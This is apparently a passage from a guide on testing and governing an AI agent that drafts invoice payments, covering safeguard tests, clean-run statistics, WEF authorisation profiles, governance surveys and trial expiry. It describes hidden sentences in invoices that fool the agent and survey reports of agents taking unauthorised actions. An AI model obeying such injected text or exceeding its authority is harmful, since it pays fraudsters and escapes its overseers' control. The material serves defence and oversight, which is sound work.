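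The tester should judge each result by looking at the affected system. OpenAI advises following the path to that system and confirming that the control limits the outcome. For a payment, the tester should check the bank account instead of relying on the agent's report. If the payment system blocks an attempt, the safeguard has passed, but the attempt is still a reason to examine the agent.

A failed approval service deserves special attention because programmers often write software to carry on when another service does not answer. The cyber agencies recommend that agents instead stop by default and pass the matter to a person. A payment program that pays when the approval service does not answer does not follow this recommendation.

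The stop order matters too. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports on a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Security, which sells security products. Only 17.5% said they could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly in live use. Most could only intervene by hand or take the application offline.

OpenAI also recommends testing tools in combination. For example, a tester might let the agent read a contract, then try to get the price into the text that accompanies a bank transfer.

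Tests that involve the model need many repetitions, because the model may ignore a hidden instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. A limit in ordinary code gives the same result each time under the same conditions, so a few attempts at each boundary, such as €499.99, €500 and €500.01, show most of what the tester needs to know. The tester should also send some normal invoices through, because a payment system that refuses everything would pass all four tests in the table.

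### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose the agent processes 300 invoices without a single unauthorised action. Its true rate of such actions could be zero, but it could also be low enough that 300 invoices happened not to include one. If the rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

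(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 runs, this gives just under 1%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one unauthorised action in 300 runs would have been more than 95%. At 2,000 invoices a month, a rate of 1% still means about 20 unauthorised actions.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Unauthorised actions a month at that limit | Working days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
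| 300 | 1% | 20 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 30 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 1 | 60 |

If one unauthorised action occurs in the 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or 31 a month. The manufacturer should fix the number of runs beforehand, because a team that can stop at any time may stop when the results look good only by chance.

These limits assume that the runs are independent and that the checks catch every unauthorised action. If either assumption is wrong, the limits are too low. If the 300 invoices come from only 30 suppliers, and the agent's mistakes depend entirely on the supplier's layout, the runs provide only about as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the limit is nearly 10%. If the checks catch only 80% of unauthorised actions, the limit for 300 clean runs rises from 1% to about 1.25%, or 25 a month.

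#### Why the calculation fails against an attacker

The calculation applies to invoices like those in the test. For each kind of invoice x, let w(x) be its share of the mail and f(x) the chance that the agent acts wrongly on it. The trial estimates the average

p = Σ w(x) f(x),

but a fraudster can choose the x with the highest f(x) and send nothing else.

A hidden sentence might fool the agent 80% of the time but turn up by chance in only one of 100,000 ordinary invoices. It would add just 0.0008 percentage points to the agent's average failure rate, and 3,000 invoices would have about a 3% chance of including it. The manufacturer could easily record 3,000 clean runs and still lose money to four of the first five emails from a fraudster who has found the sentence. The *BrowseSafe++* results described earlier show how wide the gap between average failure rates and failure rates under attack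 can be once attackers revise their texts.

More clean runs on ordinary mail do not solve this. Deliberate attacks by a skilled tester help, but a tester who finds nothing may be less inventive than the fraudster. The manufacturer should therefore assume that an attack succeeds and work out what the remaining limits allow. With the daily cap, the agent could pay out at most €2,000 a day, and only to suppliers already on record.

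#### Why a change resets the count

A clean run is evidence only about the combination of model, instructions, tools and data that was tested, so the World Economic Forum wants each test result tied to the exact version that produced it. If the manufacturer replaces the model, it has no clean runs for the new system, however similar the two models seem.

Tools can change without anyone at the company deciding to change them. OpenAI gives the example of a read-only connector that gains the ability to write after an update, and recommends blocking the new action until its owner has reviewed it. The manufacturer should also keep using the same model version where the provider allows this, and ask for notice before the provider retires it.

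After a change, the administrator can rerun the safeguard tests in about an hour. The agent then returns to a stage that requires human approval while it completes new runs. Old invoices are useful for spotting a sudden decline in the agent's performance, if the suppliers' contracts allow the manufacturer to keep using them. They become weaker evidence once someone has rewritten the agent's instructions to fix mistakes on those invoices.

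Applied strictly, this rule could permanently keep an agent out of the last stage, because each count takes six weeks and models change often. A workable compromise is to require the full count after a new model or a new power, and a smaller sample after a change in wording. This compromise rests on judgement, without a statistical guarantee. It is easier to defend if ordinary code enforces the important limits, because a new model does not change the payment program's €500 check.

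### The World Economic Forum's authorisation process

The World Economic Forum found that organisations could usually describe what an agent was capable of but struggled to define what it was authorised to do. Its playbook therefore introduces the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP), a written authorisation for an agent in one workflow. The same software needs a second profile if another department uses it for different work.

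| Section | What it records | Possible entry for the invoice trial |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | The agent's purpose and what lies outside it | Match invoices and draft payments; never negotiate or renew anything |
| B. Operating context | Users, systems, kinds of data and jurisdictions | Accounts department, three record systems, confidential prices, EU |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Actions that are permitted, conditional or prohibited, with an approver for each consequential one | Drafting permitted; payment needs the clerk; deletion prohibited |
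| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means that enforces each limit | Read-only credential, payment program, network gateway |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results, and what the agent must achieve before it gets more authority | 300 clean runs before drafts, 3,000 before unaided payments |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | What happened in use and every change of version | Alerts, refused requests, date of each model update |
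| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the agent, and when they must decide again | Finance manager and head of security; review by 31 May |

The company fills in the profile over three phases. In the first, it classifies the risk and designs the limits and tests. In the second, it builds the controls, tries the agent in a sandbox and collects signatures for live use. In the third, after launch, it monitors the agent and approves or rejects changes. A team that does not meet the requirements at the end of any phase repeats the earlier steps.

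Every agent has a deployment owner, who answers for its results, and an accountable risk owner, who approves its authority and any expansion. An operations owner supervises it in live use and steps in when it crosses a limit. Under the playbook, the company should also agree in advance on who settles disagreements between the operations owner and the risk owner. In the invoice trial, for example, the finance manager may want to let the agent pay invoices before the year-end rush, while the head of security wants another month of tests.

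Two of the requirements are especially useful for a trial. The company must set the promotion gates before the agent goes live, when nobody yet knows the results or depends on the agent. It also must not rely solely on another AI system to enforce any critical limit, so a reviewing model cannot be the only protection against a wrong payment.

The playbook draws on workshops and interviews, and it does not compare companies that used the process with companies that did not. It also lets each company set its own thresholds, so a careless team could fill in all seven sections and set every threshold too low. Capgemini, its co-author, earns money by advising companies on such processes. The World Economic Forum itself calls the model an early contribution that will need revision. The playbook lets companies match the level of detail to the risk, so the profile for a small trial can fit on two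 or three pages.

### How many companies have such governance

Larger companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey ran in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

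Governance is much less common. The main figures come from Deloitte's *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* and Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026).

| Survey | Sample | Sponsor | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, August to September 2025 | Deloitte | 21% have a mature governance model for agents |
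| McKinsey | About 500 organisations, December 2025 to January 2026 | McKinsey | About a third reach level three or higher, out of four, in governing agents |
| Market Business News | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, September 2026 | IBM | 37% say their governance can scale with their agents |
| Help Net Security | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Not named in the article | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |

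The survey questions differ, so the percentages do not measure the same thing. Deloitte's idea of maturity includes clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and complete records of their actions. Its respondents came from organisations at the leading edge of AI, so the share among ordinary companies in 2025 may well have been lower. The consultancies and IBM also sell help with the problem their surveys describe.

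Respondents probably also overestimate their own control. In the survey that Help Net Security reports, 84% claimed to have visibility into how AI systems access their data, but only 49% claimed visibility into every action. Similarly, in a larger survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, more than half of the 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87% pointed to a gap in approval and control (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

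The surveys are of little use for estimating how often agents cause trouble, because their results depend heavily on what each one counted as an incident. In McKinsey's survey, about 8% of organisations reported an AI incident. Half of Salt Security's respondents had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent, and 80% of IBM's said an AI-related incident had reached senior leaders.

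### How a trial becomes permanent without a decision

In the survey reported by Help Net Security, 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio says in the same article that companies find it hard to define a new agent's permissions and do not want to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. Companies plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, he says, but "that day rarely comes".

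In the invoice trial, this could happen through sensible steps. A clerk goes on leave in April, and the agent takes over her suppliers. In May, someone connects the stock program to the agent's drafts. The trial was supposed to end that month, but the manager is busy and the invoices are getting done, so it continues. By autumn, the administrator who built the system has left, and a colleague replaces the model because the provider has retired the old version. The manufacturer now depends on an agent that nobody chose to adopt. The agent still uses the trial's credentials, and the permissions that suppliers gave for the trial ended in May.

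The cyber agencies' procurement scenario develops similarly, because the company checks the agent's permissions only at launch while other agents gradually come to rely on its output.

An expiry date prevents this if software enforces it. The manufacturer can set the credential service to stop issuing credentials to the agent after 31 May, and make sure that all earlier ones expire by the end of that day. The agent then stops even if nobody makes a decision. With only a calendar reminder, the agent would keep running if the manager ignored it.

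Four weeks before the trial's end date, the owner should have to choose between ending the trial, extending it once to a new fixed date, and adopting the agent. Adoption needs a named permanent owner, a comparison of the agent's costs and errors with the clerk's, and renewed permission from suppliers where their contracts require it. The head of security should also sign the decision, because a manager whose department relies on the agent may renew it without much thought.

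A hard stop can disrupt payments, particularly at the end of a month. The manufacturer can reduce the problem by giving the agent no new invoices in the last week and by having the clerk process a few invoices by hand throughout the trial, so that she stays in practice. If an abrupt stop would still cause serious trouble, the company already depends on the agent and should decide openly whether it wants to.

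The World Economic Forum advises companies ending a trial to remove the agent's credentials, close any automated connections and hand its tasks to a person or a successor system. In this trial, the stock program must also stop reading the agent's drafts, or it will keep working from old figures after the agent is switched off.

Agents that employees build for themselves need the same treatment, because they often have no start or end date. The World Economic Forum says such a prototype should enter the formal process once it connects to company systems, spreads across teams or takes consequential actions. The manufacturer could give every home-made agent a credential that lasts 30 days. To renew it, an employee would have to name an owner and say what the agent does, so the company would learn about the agent before other departments relied on it.
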